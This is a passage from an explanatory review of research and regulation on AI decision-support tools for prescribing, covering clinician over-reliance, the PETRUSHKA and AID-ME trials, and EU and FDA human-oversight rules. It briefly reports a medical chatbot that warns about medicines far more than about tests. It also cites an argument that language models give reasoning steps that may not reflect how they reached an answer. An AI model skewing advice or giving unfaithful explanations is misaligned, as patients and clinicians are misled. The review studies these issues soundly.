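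The clinicians rarely brought up trust. When asked, they said they had no time during an appointment to decide whether to trust a tool. They would rather decide once, based on clinical trials, colleagues' experience or a medical society's backing. They found the charts of features contributing to a recommendation unnecessary, and one said the features felt "a little random".

In the redesigned prototype, clinicians could compare antidepressants side by side in a grid, and add or remove conditions such as fatigue to see which drugs became more or less suitable. Pointing at a drug showed all the rules and possible side effects associated with it. The dropout score appeared next to a graph of other patients' scores, with suggested next steps for patients in the highest-risk quarter. The researchers replaced the feature charts with a link to a page about how they had validated the model.

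The clinicians liked most of this, but when the output contradicted what they knew, they became confused and often abandoned the recommendation. One could not understand why a fairly healthy middle-aged woman had a high dropout risk. Another said that seeing the tricyclic nortriptyline at the top of the list would make them "take a step back" and consider whether the patient had pain or migraines that the drug might also treat.

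Jacobs and colleagues suggest that clinicians should be able to request an explanation of how and why a recommendation departs from standard care. This is sensible, but they did not test it, and people don't always use the features they ask for. In the antibiotic experiment, clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time.

Clinicians who reject surprising recommendations avoid some bizarre errors, but they also lose much of the benefit of a good tool, which can improve a decision only by suggesting something they would not have chosen. Rejecting surprises does little to stop errors that look ordinary, such as recommending venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease.

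The wish to decide only once whether to trust a tool is also hard to reconcile with human oversight. A trial might show that a tool is right for 90% of patients, but the clinician still has to work out whether a particular patient is one of the other 10%. Jacobs and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They argue that if clinicians can't examine each recommendation, someone has to determine beforehand when the tool is likely to be wrong and perhaps hide its output in those cases.

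### Similar concerns in England

d'Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, heard many of the same concerns from 15 prescribers in English primary care: ten doctors, three nurses and two pharmacists. They discussed a mock-up of a tool and a fictional patient who had depression as well as diabetes, obesity, heart disease and high blood pressure. The tool predicted how each antidepressant would affect the depression and the patient's other conditions.

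Most prescribers liked the tool, although several thought its most useful part was a short summary of the patient's record, which has little to do with AI. They worried about fitting the tool into a ten-minute appointment, and one doctor thought they would have to choose between consulting it and the guidelines.

Almost all the prescribers said that their own judgement would come first. But one doctor, looking at the mock-up's figures, said "I would struggle to go against it", partly for fear of legal trouble if the patient came to harm. Another worried that prescribers might follow the tool towards a drug they normally avoided without stopping to remember why they avoided it. These comments suggest that fear of legal trouble could lead prescribers to over-rely on the tool, though they don't show how often this would happen. Anonymous experiments with fictional patients are unlikely to capture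 this motive, since nobody can sue the participants.

### Low trust and frequent acceptance

Many people hope that clinicians will trust bad advice less and therefore reject it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses asked 68 participants (59 nurses and nine physicians) to each read 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then found out whether it was correct.

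Participants trusted incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7, after statistical adjustment. They still accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748). They did not accept 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%), but in 26 of these cases no answer was recorded, mostly because a 45-second limit expired.

Participants were clearly responding to the quality of the recommendations, since they accepted 84% of correct ones and only 50% of incorrect ones. But a review that misses half of all errors is a poor safety check, particularly when users keep learning that the tool is often wrong. The averages also don't show that participants knowingly accepted advice they distrusted, because some may have spotted an error and rejected it while others didn't notice it.

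This was a small pilot, and its 50% figure is weak evidence of how often doctors would accept a bad prescription. Nurses do not usually make all the diagnoses in primary care or prescribe independently, and the researchers did not verify participants' credentials. Every participant also saw four correct recommendations before the first incorrect one, which may have led them to trust the tool.

Doctors can also give AI advice too little weight. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were malignant, before and after seeing AI advice that was right for 19 of 24 images. The dermatologists switched to the right answer only 10% of the time when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their own right answer 86% of the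 time when the AI was wrong.

The dermatologists' trust in the system explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. Those who trusted it more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the system was wrong. Trust seems to have made them more receptive to advice in general, rather than better at judging it.

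In a review of 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI usually predicted how often they accepted its recommendations, even though clinicians often could not tell correct advice from incorrect. None of the studies examined whether those attitudes affected performance. A questionnaire about attitudes might therefore help a hospital predict how much its staff will use a tool, but not whether they will use it well.

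### Reports of changing a prescription

Clinicians can also be wrong about what they have just done. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (2026), Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues asked 22 physicians to choose an antidepressant for each of three fictional patients, first alone and then with a decision-support tool. The tool showed made-up but realistic probabilities of remission, weight gain, sexual problems and fatigue for five drugs.

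Each physician used three versions of the software. One showed only the probability of each outcome for each drug. The other two combined these probabilities into a weighted average score for each drug. A panel of psychiatrists set the weights in one version, and the physicians set their own in the other. After each patient, the physicians said whether they had changed their choice, and the researchers compared their answers with the choices the software had recorded.

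| Version | Physicians who said they changed their choice | Recorded changes | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probabilities | 54.5% | 26.3% | 3.27 |
| Experts' weights | 36.4% | 15.8% | 3.41 |
| Physician's own weights | 59.1% | 33.3% | 4.18 |

The software had no record of the initial choice for about 15% of decisions, too few to account for the gap. The percentages imply that physicians reported 33 changes in 66 decisions, while the software recorded 14 in the 56 decisions it could compare. Even if physicians had changed their choice in all ten remaining decisions, at least nine reported changes would not have happened. Some physicians may have said yes because the tool influenced their thinking, although they were asked specifically whether they had changed the treatment.

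The physicians rated the version with their own weights as significantly more useful than the other two. This fits what Jacobs and colleagues heard about patients' preferences, since a physician can give more weight to the side effect a patient most wants to avoid. Their ratings do not show that this version led to better prescriptions, because the experiment had no right answers. One psychiatrist objected to the experts' weights because weighing outcomes was the psychiatrist's job, while a primary care physician preferred them because "it felt like magic". A hospital would want to know about the psychiatrist's objection before buying such a tool, and should probably worry about the primary care physician's reason for liking it.

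### Where self-reports are useful

Interviews are a good way to find practical problems because prescribers know their working conditions better than researchers do. The English prescribers pointed out that they could not show patients a screen during a telephone consultation. They also wanted the tool built into the medical record. One reason was that a separate program might display one patient's predictions while the prescriber had another patient's record open, a risk that an experiment presenting one vignette at a time would not reveal.

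In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 43% of surveyed clinicians were interested in AI support for assessing depression, 33% were not, and 23% felt they had too little information to decide. Developers could use such answers to plan training or decide where to try a tool first.

The same methods provide much weaker evidence of safety. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought AI might help reduce errors in psychiatric care, but they could not know whether they would notice the errors it introduced. A clinician who misses a dangerous drug interaction has no reason to report a problem and may honestly describe the tool as helpful.

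Researchers still often treat opinions as the main result. In the vignette study *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, the primary outcomes were physicians' confidence in the tool and their belief that it had improved care, while their decision whether to prescribe an SSRI was only exploratory. Jackson and colleagues report that just five of the 45 studies in their review measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three, it is difficult to tell whether clinicians who say they are cautious reject bad recommendations more often than good ones.

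## Trials with patients

Two randomised trials have tested whether patients do better when a prediction tool helps to choose their antidepressant, which opinions and vignettes cannot show. Both reported a benefit. PETRUSHKA gives the better evidence because it was fairly large, whereas AID-ME was small and ended early. In a third experiment, at a Chinese hospital, researchers gave a chatbot to patients, not to their doctors, and found that it changed what the doctors prescribed.

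### How PETRUSHKA selects three drugs

PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool that a clinician and patient use together during a consultation. Using it takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). For each antidepressant, the tool predicts the severity of the patient's symptoms after eight weeks, the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug, and the risk of each side effect.

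Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how they built it. To predict symptoms, they first trained a model on the English primary care records of 187,757 patients taking fluoxetine. They then used 130 randomised trials, with about 40,000 participants, to estimate how much better or worse similar patients would do on other drugs. The tool adds the two together:

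predicted symptoms on drug X = predicted symptoms on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

Suppose that a patient's predicted symptom score on fluoxetine is 12, and that similar patients score one point lower on vortioxetine. The prediction for vortioxetine is then 11.

This is a sensible way to combine the data, because the records show how ordinary patients fare, while the randomised trials compare the drugs more fairly. The fluoxetine model's predictions were off by an average of 4.6 points, which is a lot on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. But an error in a patient's fluoxetine prediction shifts the predictions for all the other drugs equally, so it doesn't change how the drugs are ranked.

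The tool also starts from one reference drug when it predicts side effects and whether a patient will stop treatment, but the differences it uses between drugs are averages across all trial participants. It therefore ranks the drugs in the same order for every patient, for example by nausea risk, although the size of the risk varies. Most of the tailoring has to come from the symptom predictions, which take account of age, gender and particular symptoms, and from what the patient wants.

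Patients say which side effects they would most like to avoid. Symptoms, stopping treatment and side effects each count for a third of a drug's overall score, and the tool uses the patient's answers to weight individual side effects within the last third.

The clinician can first exclude drugs that don't suit the patient's medical history or other medicines. The screen then shows the three highest-scoring drugs, with dots for the strength of each recommendation and the predicted risks of five side effects. Each drug's name appears only after someone selects that drug.

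Hiding the drug names makes it harder to fall back on a familiar drug. It also means that a clinician who knows, for example, that venlafaxine is a poor choice for a patient with heart disease has to exclude it beforehand or object after the patient has picked it.

### Fewer patients stopped their drug

Researchers randomly assigned 540 adults with depression, at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, to PETRUSHKA or usual care. According to the trial's registration record, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), clinicians in the usual-care group were to choose a drug using only their own judgement.

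The main outcome was whether patients stopped the prescribed drug within eight weeks. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group stopped, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. After statistical adjustment, the risk of stopping was 38% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 12 to 56%).

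About one more patient in every ten stayed on the drug with the tool than without it. Roughly six of those ten percentage points came from fewer patients stopping because of side effects (9% with the tool and 16% without it).

Some patients who stop one antidepressant continue treatment with another. By eight weeks, 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026). Patients who switch still lose weeks, so avoiding a switch is worthwhile.

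### A large change in prescribing

The two groups received very different drugs. The table shows the three most common in each group, as reported in Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026).

| Rank | With PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirtazapine (29%) | Sertraline (52%) |
| 2 | Escitalopram (28%) | Citalopram (15%) |
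| 3 | Vortioxetine (24%) | Fluoxetine (9%) |

Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81% of prescriptions with PETRUSHKA. In usual care they made up at most 24%, because the other three drugs accounted for 76%. The tool therefore changed the drug for at least 57 in every 100 patients. By the rough estimates given earlier, recommendations in the antidepressant experiment changed only about 4% of choices when correct and 16% when incorrect.

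PETRUSHKA's procedure probably explains much of this contrast. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment could ignore the recommendation and choose any drug. In PETRUSHKA, the patient chose from the tool's shortlist of three drugs, so following the tool was the default and departing from it took some effort.

It is less clear how much the tool personalised treatment. Four in five patients got one of the same three drugs, and a leaflet recommending those three to everybody might have achieved a similar result, but the trial didn't test this.

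The same clinicians could treat patients in both groups, a limitation the investigators acknowledge. A family doctor who had seen the tool suggest vortioxetine might have started prescribing it in usual care too, making the groups more alike. Sertraline was still at 52% in usual care, so this probably didn't happen much.

### Primary care and psychiatry

Almost all the benefit came from primary care, where 36 of 226 patients (16%) in the PETRUSHKA group stopped taking their drug, compared with 66 of 234 (28%) in the usual-care group. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists.

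Subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients treated by psychiatrists. Five of the 15 treated with the tool stopped, as did three of the 18 treated without it. With so few patients, the trial would probably have missed a considerable benefit from the tool, or a harm. The psychiatrists' patients were also in Canada, while the primary care patients were in Brazil and the UK, so any real difference between the groups might have come from the country instead of the clinician's specialty.

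It is still reasonable to expect less benefit in psychiatry. In an editorial that Psychiatric Times summarises, Gregory Simon suggests that psychiatrists know more about the newer drugs, and that patients who see a specialist may be more determined to continue treatment. If so, psychiatrists, who made up 89% of participants in the antidepressant experiment, were a poor group in which to look for a benefit.

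### Symptoms and missing data

PETRUSHKA had no significant effect on depression or anxiety at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group reported milder depression, averaging 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 27, compared with 9.2 in usual care. They also reported less anxiety (4.6 compared with 5.8, on a scale from 0 to 21).

These later results are much weaker than the result for stopping. Only 129 patients in each group supplied depression scores at 24 weeks, about half of those who joined. If patients doing badly on the tool's recommendation were especially likely to drop out of follow-up, the remaining scores would make the tool look better than it was.

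Patients also knew which group they were in, and patients who help choose a drug with a new AI tool may expect to feel better and report milder symptoms. Assessors who didn't know the patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News. That makes it doubtful that the tool improved depression itself, though missing data could have distorted the assessors' results too.

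### Better matching or more involvement

Knowing their group could also have influenced whether patients kept taking the drug. A patient who has weighed the side effects and picked a drug may put up with a few weeks of nausea that would make another patient quit. PETRUSHKA could therefore have worked even if its predictions were no better than a clinician's guess.

The trial can't separate these explanations, because patients in the PETRUSHKA group got both the predictions and the questions about their preferences. The lead investigator, Andrea Cipriani, acknowledges this in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* and says that separating them would require a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one.

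A factorial trial would have four groups. One would get usual care, one would discuss side effects without seeing predictions, one would get a drug based on predictions alone, and one would get both the discussion and the predictions. If the second group did as well as the fourth, clinics could get the benefit by asking patients a few questions, without a prediction model. Cipriani's team is planning a double-blind trial to test this.

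The whole package probably helps patients in primary care stay on their first drug, but the trial doesn't establish that machine learning was responsible.

### AID-ME: a striking result from very few patients

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested software that includes the remission model described at the start of this report. They randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States to two groups. One group could use the software. The other received training on treatment guidelines and the results of their patients' symptom questionnaires, which the software group also had. Neither the patients nor the assessors who rated their symptoms knew which group the patients' clinician was in.

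After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (29%) in the software group were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group (p = 0.01).

The absence of remissions among the 19 control patients is suspicious, as Benrimoh and colleagues more or less concede. Similar patients in earlier research had remission rates of about 10%, so the researchers would have expected about two remissions. If the true rate was 10%, there was still a 14% chance of seeing none. With two remissions in the control group, the same statistical test would give a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant.

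The test also treated the 61 patients as independent, although each clinician's strengths and weaknesses affected all of that clinician's patients. Only 27 of the 47 clinicians recruited any patients.

Recruitment was also uneven, with 53 patients entering the software group and 21 the control group. Clinicians with the software may have been more enthusiastic about the trial and so treated their patients more attentively. The researchers had hoped to correct the imbalance, but the money ran out after delays caused by the COVID-19 pandemic.

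Even if the benefit was real, the AI predictions may not have produced it. The software also tracked symptoms and guided clinicians through treatment guidelines, with standard doses and options for patients who weren't improving. Clinicians opened the AI predictions at 67% of first visits but only 7% of second visits, and almost never after that, partly because the model was designed to advise only on the initial choice of treatment. They used the guideline component at 68 to 80% of the first four visits. That component could have helped by prompting them to change a treatment that wasn't working.

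The article doesn't report how often clinicians prescribed the treatment the model ranked first. A clinician who opened the predictions may have followed them, rejected them or already had the same drug in mind.

Aifred Health, which developed the software, helped fund and design the trial, and many of the researchers were employees or shareholders of the company. This is a good reason to want the larger, independent trial that Benrimoh and colleagues call for, though the ties don't make the result wrong.

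### Advice that arrives with the patient

Clinicians using PETRUSHKA or AID-ME's software knew that a tool was involved. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible route, through patients. In June 2025, they randomly selected patients who had booked appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, and offered them a link to a medical chatbot, a language model that asked about symptoms and gave general advice. The main analysis covered 11,666 visits to the same 117 doctors, comparing visits by patients who had received the offer, about half the total, with visits by those who had not.

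Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Offering access still lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 points.

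The chatbot's conversations showed the same pattern. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but gave no caution with 94.5% of its test recommendations. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies.

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a bad drug recommendation could get a company sued but an unnecessary test costs it nothing. This is plausible, though concern for patients' safety would also lead to caution about drugs. When the researchers put the same questions to six other language models, all six recommended tests more freely than medicines. Across the models, 10 to 56% of medicine mentions recommended the drug without any caution, so the effect on prescribing could depend heavily on which chatbot a patient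 uses.

The chatbot's advice reduced prescribing most among doctors who said they were open to medical knowledge that patients had found elsewhere, and hardly changed it among those who thought patients should strictly follow doctors' orders. Doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, which suggests they were responding to individual patients rather than revising their own views about drugs.

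It is unclear whether this was good for patients. The offer reduced prescriptions for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, which doctors in China often overprescribe, and patients were slightly less likely to return within two weeks. But nobody checked whether the patients who left without a prescription had needed one. In a survey with a low response rate, 84.5% of patients with access intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it.

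This route makes human oversight difficult, because a hospital usually monitors only the software it has bought. The doctors in Sichuan had no recommendation on their screens to accept or reject, and the hospital hadn't told them about the experiment. Most surveyed users (81%) said they had told their doctor about the chatbot, but a doctor who hears that a patient is worried about side effects may not know where the worry came from.

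### Why a benefit doesn't mean that clinicians catch errors

PETRUSHKA helped patients on average, while the recommendations in the antidepressant experiment had no average effect on clinicians' choices. These findings are compatible because the experiment's researchers deliberately made a third of the recommendations wrong, which cancelled out the small gain from the correct ones. PETRUSHKA's developers tried to make every recommendation a good one, and a tool that is seldom wrong can help patients even if clinicians never notice its mistakes.

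A trial that measures average outcomes shows only the net effect of a tool's benefits and harms. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, PETRUSHKA's good recommendations keep 110 from stopping their drug and its bad ones cause six to stop. The share who stop would then fall by 10.4 percentage points, about what the trial found. If clinicians caught all six bad recommendations, it would fall by 11 points. The trial's estimate is uncertain by about seven points in either direction, so it is too imprecise to show whether clinicians caught all the bad recommendations or none.

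Trials of this size also reveal little about rare, serious harm. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* reports that the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool or the drugs it selected. However, a true rate of about one in 80 could still produce no such events among 241 patients.

The PETRUSHKA trial also excluded many of the patients for whom a wrong drug would be most dangerous. Its ISRCTN entry lists exclusions for pregnancy, abnormal heart rhythms, a recent heart attack, poorly controlled epilepsy and suicidal plans. These exclusions were appropriate for a trial, but a clinic that adopts the tool will see such patients and will depend on its clinicians to rule out unsuitable drugs. Cipriani warns against automatically trusting any such tool, because its predictions may not hold for people unlike those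 in its data.

Researchers can plant dangerous recommendations in vignettes, but can't ethically do so in the care of real patients. They could instead record every recommendation and what the clinician prescribed, then ask specialists to judge both without knowing which was the tool's. That would show how often the tool was wrong in practice and how many of its errors reached a patient.

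## Clinicians as a safeguard against AI errors

People often cite the clinician's final decision as a safeguard against a tool's mistakes, and EU and US rules both rely partly on it. This safeguard can protect a patient from a wrong recommendation only if the clinician notices the error, knows a better treatment, is willing to override the tool, and has the time and authority to do so.

Small failure rates compound across these four steps. If clinicians succeeded at each step 90% of the time after succeeding at the earlier ones, they would correct only about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

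### Where the safeguard can fail

Clinicians are best at noticing extreme errors. Physicians in a simulated ward stopped 83% of dangerous doses, but nurses and physicians in a pilot study that used vignettes accepted half of a language model's wrong recommendations. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

After rejecting an unsuitable drug, a clinician still has to choose a suitable one. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment scored poorly even without advice, so some who rejected venlafaxine may have prescribed something equally unsuitable.

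Clinicians also have to act on their doubts. One doctor in the English interviews expected to find it hard to go against a tool, partly for fear of legal trouble. In the simulated ward, physicians closed a similar share of the gap between their own dose and the recommended one whether the recommendation was safe or dangerous.

Employers largely determine how much time and authority clinicians have. Steps that force people to think about AI advice before accepting it reduced over-reliance in experiments with members of the public, but they take time, and the average US primary care appointment lasts only 20 minutes. Junior physicians in the ward often wanted a second opinion, which requires a senior colleague to be free.

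### The EU's human oversight rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Users must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it.

Developers must also enable users to stay alert to "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias it mentions.

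Knowing that AI advice can be wrong may not be enough for clinicians to catch its errors. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the rule puts too much of the burden on developers and does not adequately address how design and working context cause the bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias may be hard to enforce. Regulators can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a tired doctor remembers it late in a shift.

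The Act also makes hospitals partly responsible for those conditions. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But an amendment in July 2026 weakened a more general duty to train staff. According to the law firm Cooley, developers and users of AI no longer have to "ensure" that their staff know enough about it. The Commission and national governments must instead support them in developing that knowledge.

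The Act does not require two people to confirm a recommended dose of noradrenaline, but it is stricter about some other uses of AI. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

### Which clinical tools the EU rule covers

Under guidance endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the medical device rules require an independent body to assess it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the same two conditions for regulated products in general.

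Devices in Class IIa and above must undergo independent assessment. Software that informs treatment decisions about individual patients generally falls into those classes, so a commercial tool that recommends antidepressants or drug doses for sepsis would normally count as high-risk.

The MDCG's guidance places devices that a hospital makes for its own use outside the high-risk category. A general-purpose chatbot would probably also fall outside it, because software counts as a medical device only if its developer intends it for a medical purpose. A doctor could therefore get the same bad advice from a regulated tool and an unregulated chatbot.

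Developers cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a clinician will check the output, because human involvement does not affect the classification, according to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being classified as high-risk.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

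Some tools may avoid the duties for much longer. According to Cooley, a developer that lawfully puts a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The medical device rules would still apply. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports efforts to stop devices from falling under more than one framework, so the duties could change again before 2028.

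### The FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a tool can exempt it from regulation as a medical device. Congress set four conditions for this exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

To qualify, software must:

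- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- work with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or guidelines
- support a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software

Software that ranks treatments can qualify. One of the FDA's examples ranks chemotherapy drugs using a patient's diagnosis and demographics and a database of clinical studies. A tool that ranks antidepressants from a patient's history could plausibly qualify too. Software that names only one treatment normally fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients rather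 than professionals remains a device.

The FDA says automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. It considers the bias worse in urgent situations, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. A tool that suggests vasopressor doses for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure would probably fail, but one that uses daily blood tests to suggest several options for intravenous fluids could pass.

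The table compares how the two sets of rules deal with the four steps.

| What the clinician needs | EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| To notice the error | Developers must help users understand the tool's limits and stay aware of automation bias | Developers should describe the method, data and patient details behind a recommendation |
| To know a better treatment | Hospitals must choose competent, trained people | The FDA's examples assume that clinicians have enough training to assess the sources |
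| To be willing to override | No direct requirement beyond awareness of automation bias | Clinicians should rely mainly on their own judgement |
| To have time and authority | Users must be able to reverse the output, and hospitals must give them authority and support | Software for urgent decisions does not qualify |

Neither sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians have to catch.

### Does seeing the basis help clinicians reject bad advice?

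There is little evidence that clinicians will catch a recommendation's errors if they can review the basis for it. In the antidepressant experiment, explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. Clinicians may not look at them at all, and those in the antibiotic experiment seldom did.

The FDA does recommend much more information than those explanations contained. It says developers should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and identify any patient groups for whom it performs unreliably. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. In the chemotherapy example, the software shows the warnings and contraindications from each drug's label.

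Those warnings could be more useful than a list of features. The US label for venlafaxine warns about raised blood pressure, and a clinician who saw this next to the recommendation might remember the patient's heart disease. Clinicians in the antibiotic experiment had national guidance in front of them and generally resisted wrong advice. None of the antidepressant or sepsis experiments tested a display like the one the FDA describes, so it may work better than the explanations they tested.

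More information also takes longer to read. The FDA recommends putting the details most relevant to the decision first, but the primary care clinicians whom Jacobs and colleagues interviewed said they had no time during an appointment to decide whether to trust a tool.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that users can accept a model's wrong answer even when an explanation accurately describes how the model reached it. The paper cites a study in which some participants, shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It argues that the risk is greater with language models because they present their output as a series of reasoned steps that may not reflect how they produced it.

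The paper draws on an argument by the ethicist Alex John London, who compares AI tools with drugs. Doctors don't always know exactly how a drug works, but they can prescribe it with confidence if good clinical studies show it helps patients like theirs. By the same reasoning, evidence of how a tool performs in use is a better basis for relying on it than an explanation of each output.

That comparison has limits because a clinical study can show that a tool usually helps, but a clinician still needs patient-specific information to recognise an exception. The FDA's condition is therefore a reasonable transparency requirement, but meeting it is weak evidence that a tool is safe. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

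### False security and misplaced blame

Critics of human oversight argue that it can do harm by reassuring people without protecting them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that such policies give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

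Green wrote about governments, but a hospital could make the same mistake. It might buy a mediocre tool because its doctors can always reject the tool's recommendations, then give them too little time to check the output.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an accident takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators, even though they had only partial control over complex automated systems.

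This could happen with prescribing. Suppose a tool recommends venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease, a rushed family doctor accepts it, and the patient has a stroke. The developer can say that the doctor was free to reject the advice, and the hospital can cite its policy that clinicians make the final decision, even though the doctor did not choose the tool or the length of the appointment.

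None of the prescribing experiments measured who gets blamed, so this objection rests on argument and cases from other fields. It also makes sense to hold clinicians partly responsible, because they would have less reason to check advice if they could never be at fault for accepting it when it is bad.

### The case for keeping and improving oversight

Physicians in the simulated ward stopped most of the dangerous doses, and Festor and colleagues conclude that human oversight is important for safety. Clinicians also have information that a model lacks, such as which side effects a patient most wants to avoid. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong for medicine.

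Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals could strengthen that check by teaching staff which patients a tool is meant for and where it is likely to fail, and perhaps by letting junior doctors use some tools only when senior advice is available. They suspect that a short briefing would have stopped the nurse from persuading two physicians to accept a dangerous dose, but they did not test this.

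Better design also has some experimental support, including from the trial in which traffic lights and accuracy information improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

Designers should prevent errors where they can rather than leave them to the clinician. The MDCG treats human oversight as one way of controlling risk. It says manufacturers should first make the device itself as safe as possible, then add protections such as alarms, and finally provide safety information. By that order, blocking extreme doses automatically is preferable to a warning about automation bias, which is a last resort.

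The MDCG also recognises that human intervention can be dangerous. For example, interrupting a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical point in an operation could put the patient at risk. A clinician who rejects a good treatment recommendation can also do harm, though rarely so dramatically.

Jacobs and colleagues expect clinicians to have to cope with imperfect tools, but do not think they should be "solely responsible for identifying algorithmic errors or biases". If responsibility were shared, developers would prevent the errors they can foresee and disclose the model's weaknesses. Hospitals would provide time and senior support, and clinicians would look for reasons the advice might not suit a particular patient.

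### Testing the clinician and the tool together

Jacobs and colleagues also argue that a model's accuracy alone is not enough to show how it will perform in practice. A regulator looking only at their simulated tool's accuracy would have expected a large improvement, but clinicians did no better with the tool than without it.

One response is to require developers to test clinicians and the tool together before hospitals can use it. Green proposes a similar rule for government agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit both to public review. This would move the burden of proof from the individual user to the institution.

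EU law may already provide a basis for such tests. According to the MDCG, the AI Act requires developers to validate human oversight in high-risk medical AI, and the medical device rules require them to reduce the risk of user error. But developers can largely choose their own methods, and the MDCG does not ask for a test with deliberate errors. Its guidance is not legally binding.

Tests could delay useful tools or favour large companies, and they cost money, though they need not be very expensive. Jacobs and colleagues spent less than $5,000 on gift cards for their 240 participants, although a regulator would want better checks on who took part. A simulated ward costs more per physician, so it makes sense to reserve it for tools whose errors could quickly kill someone.

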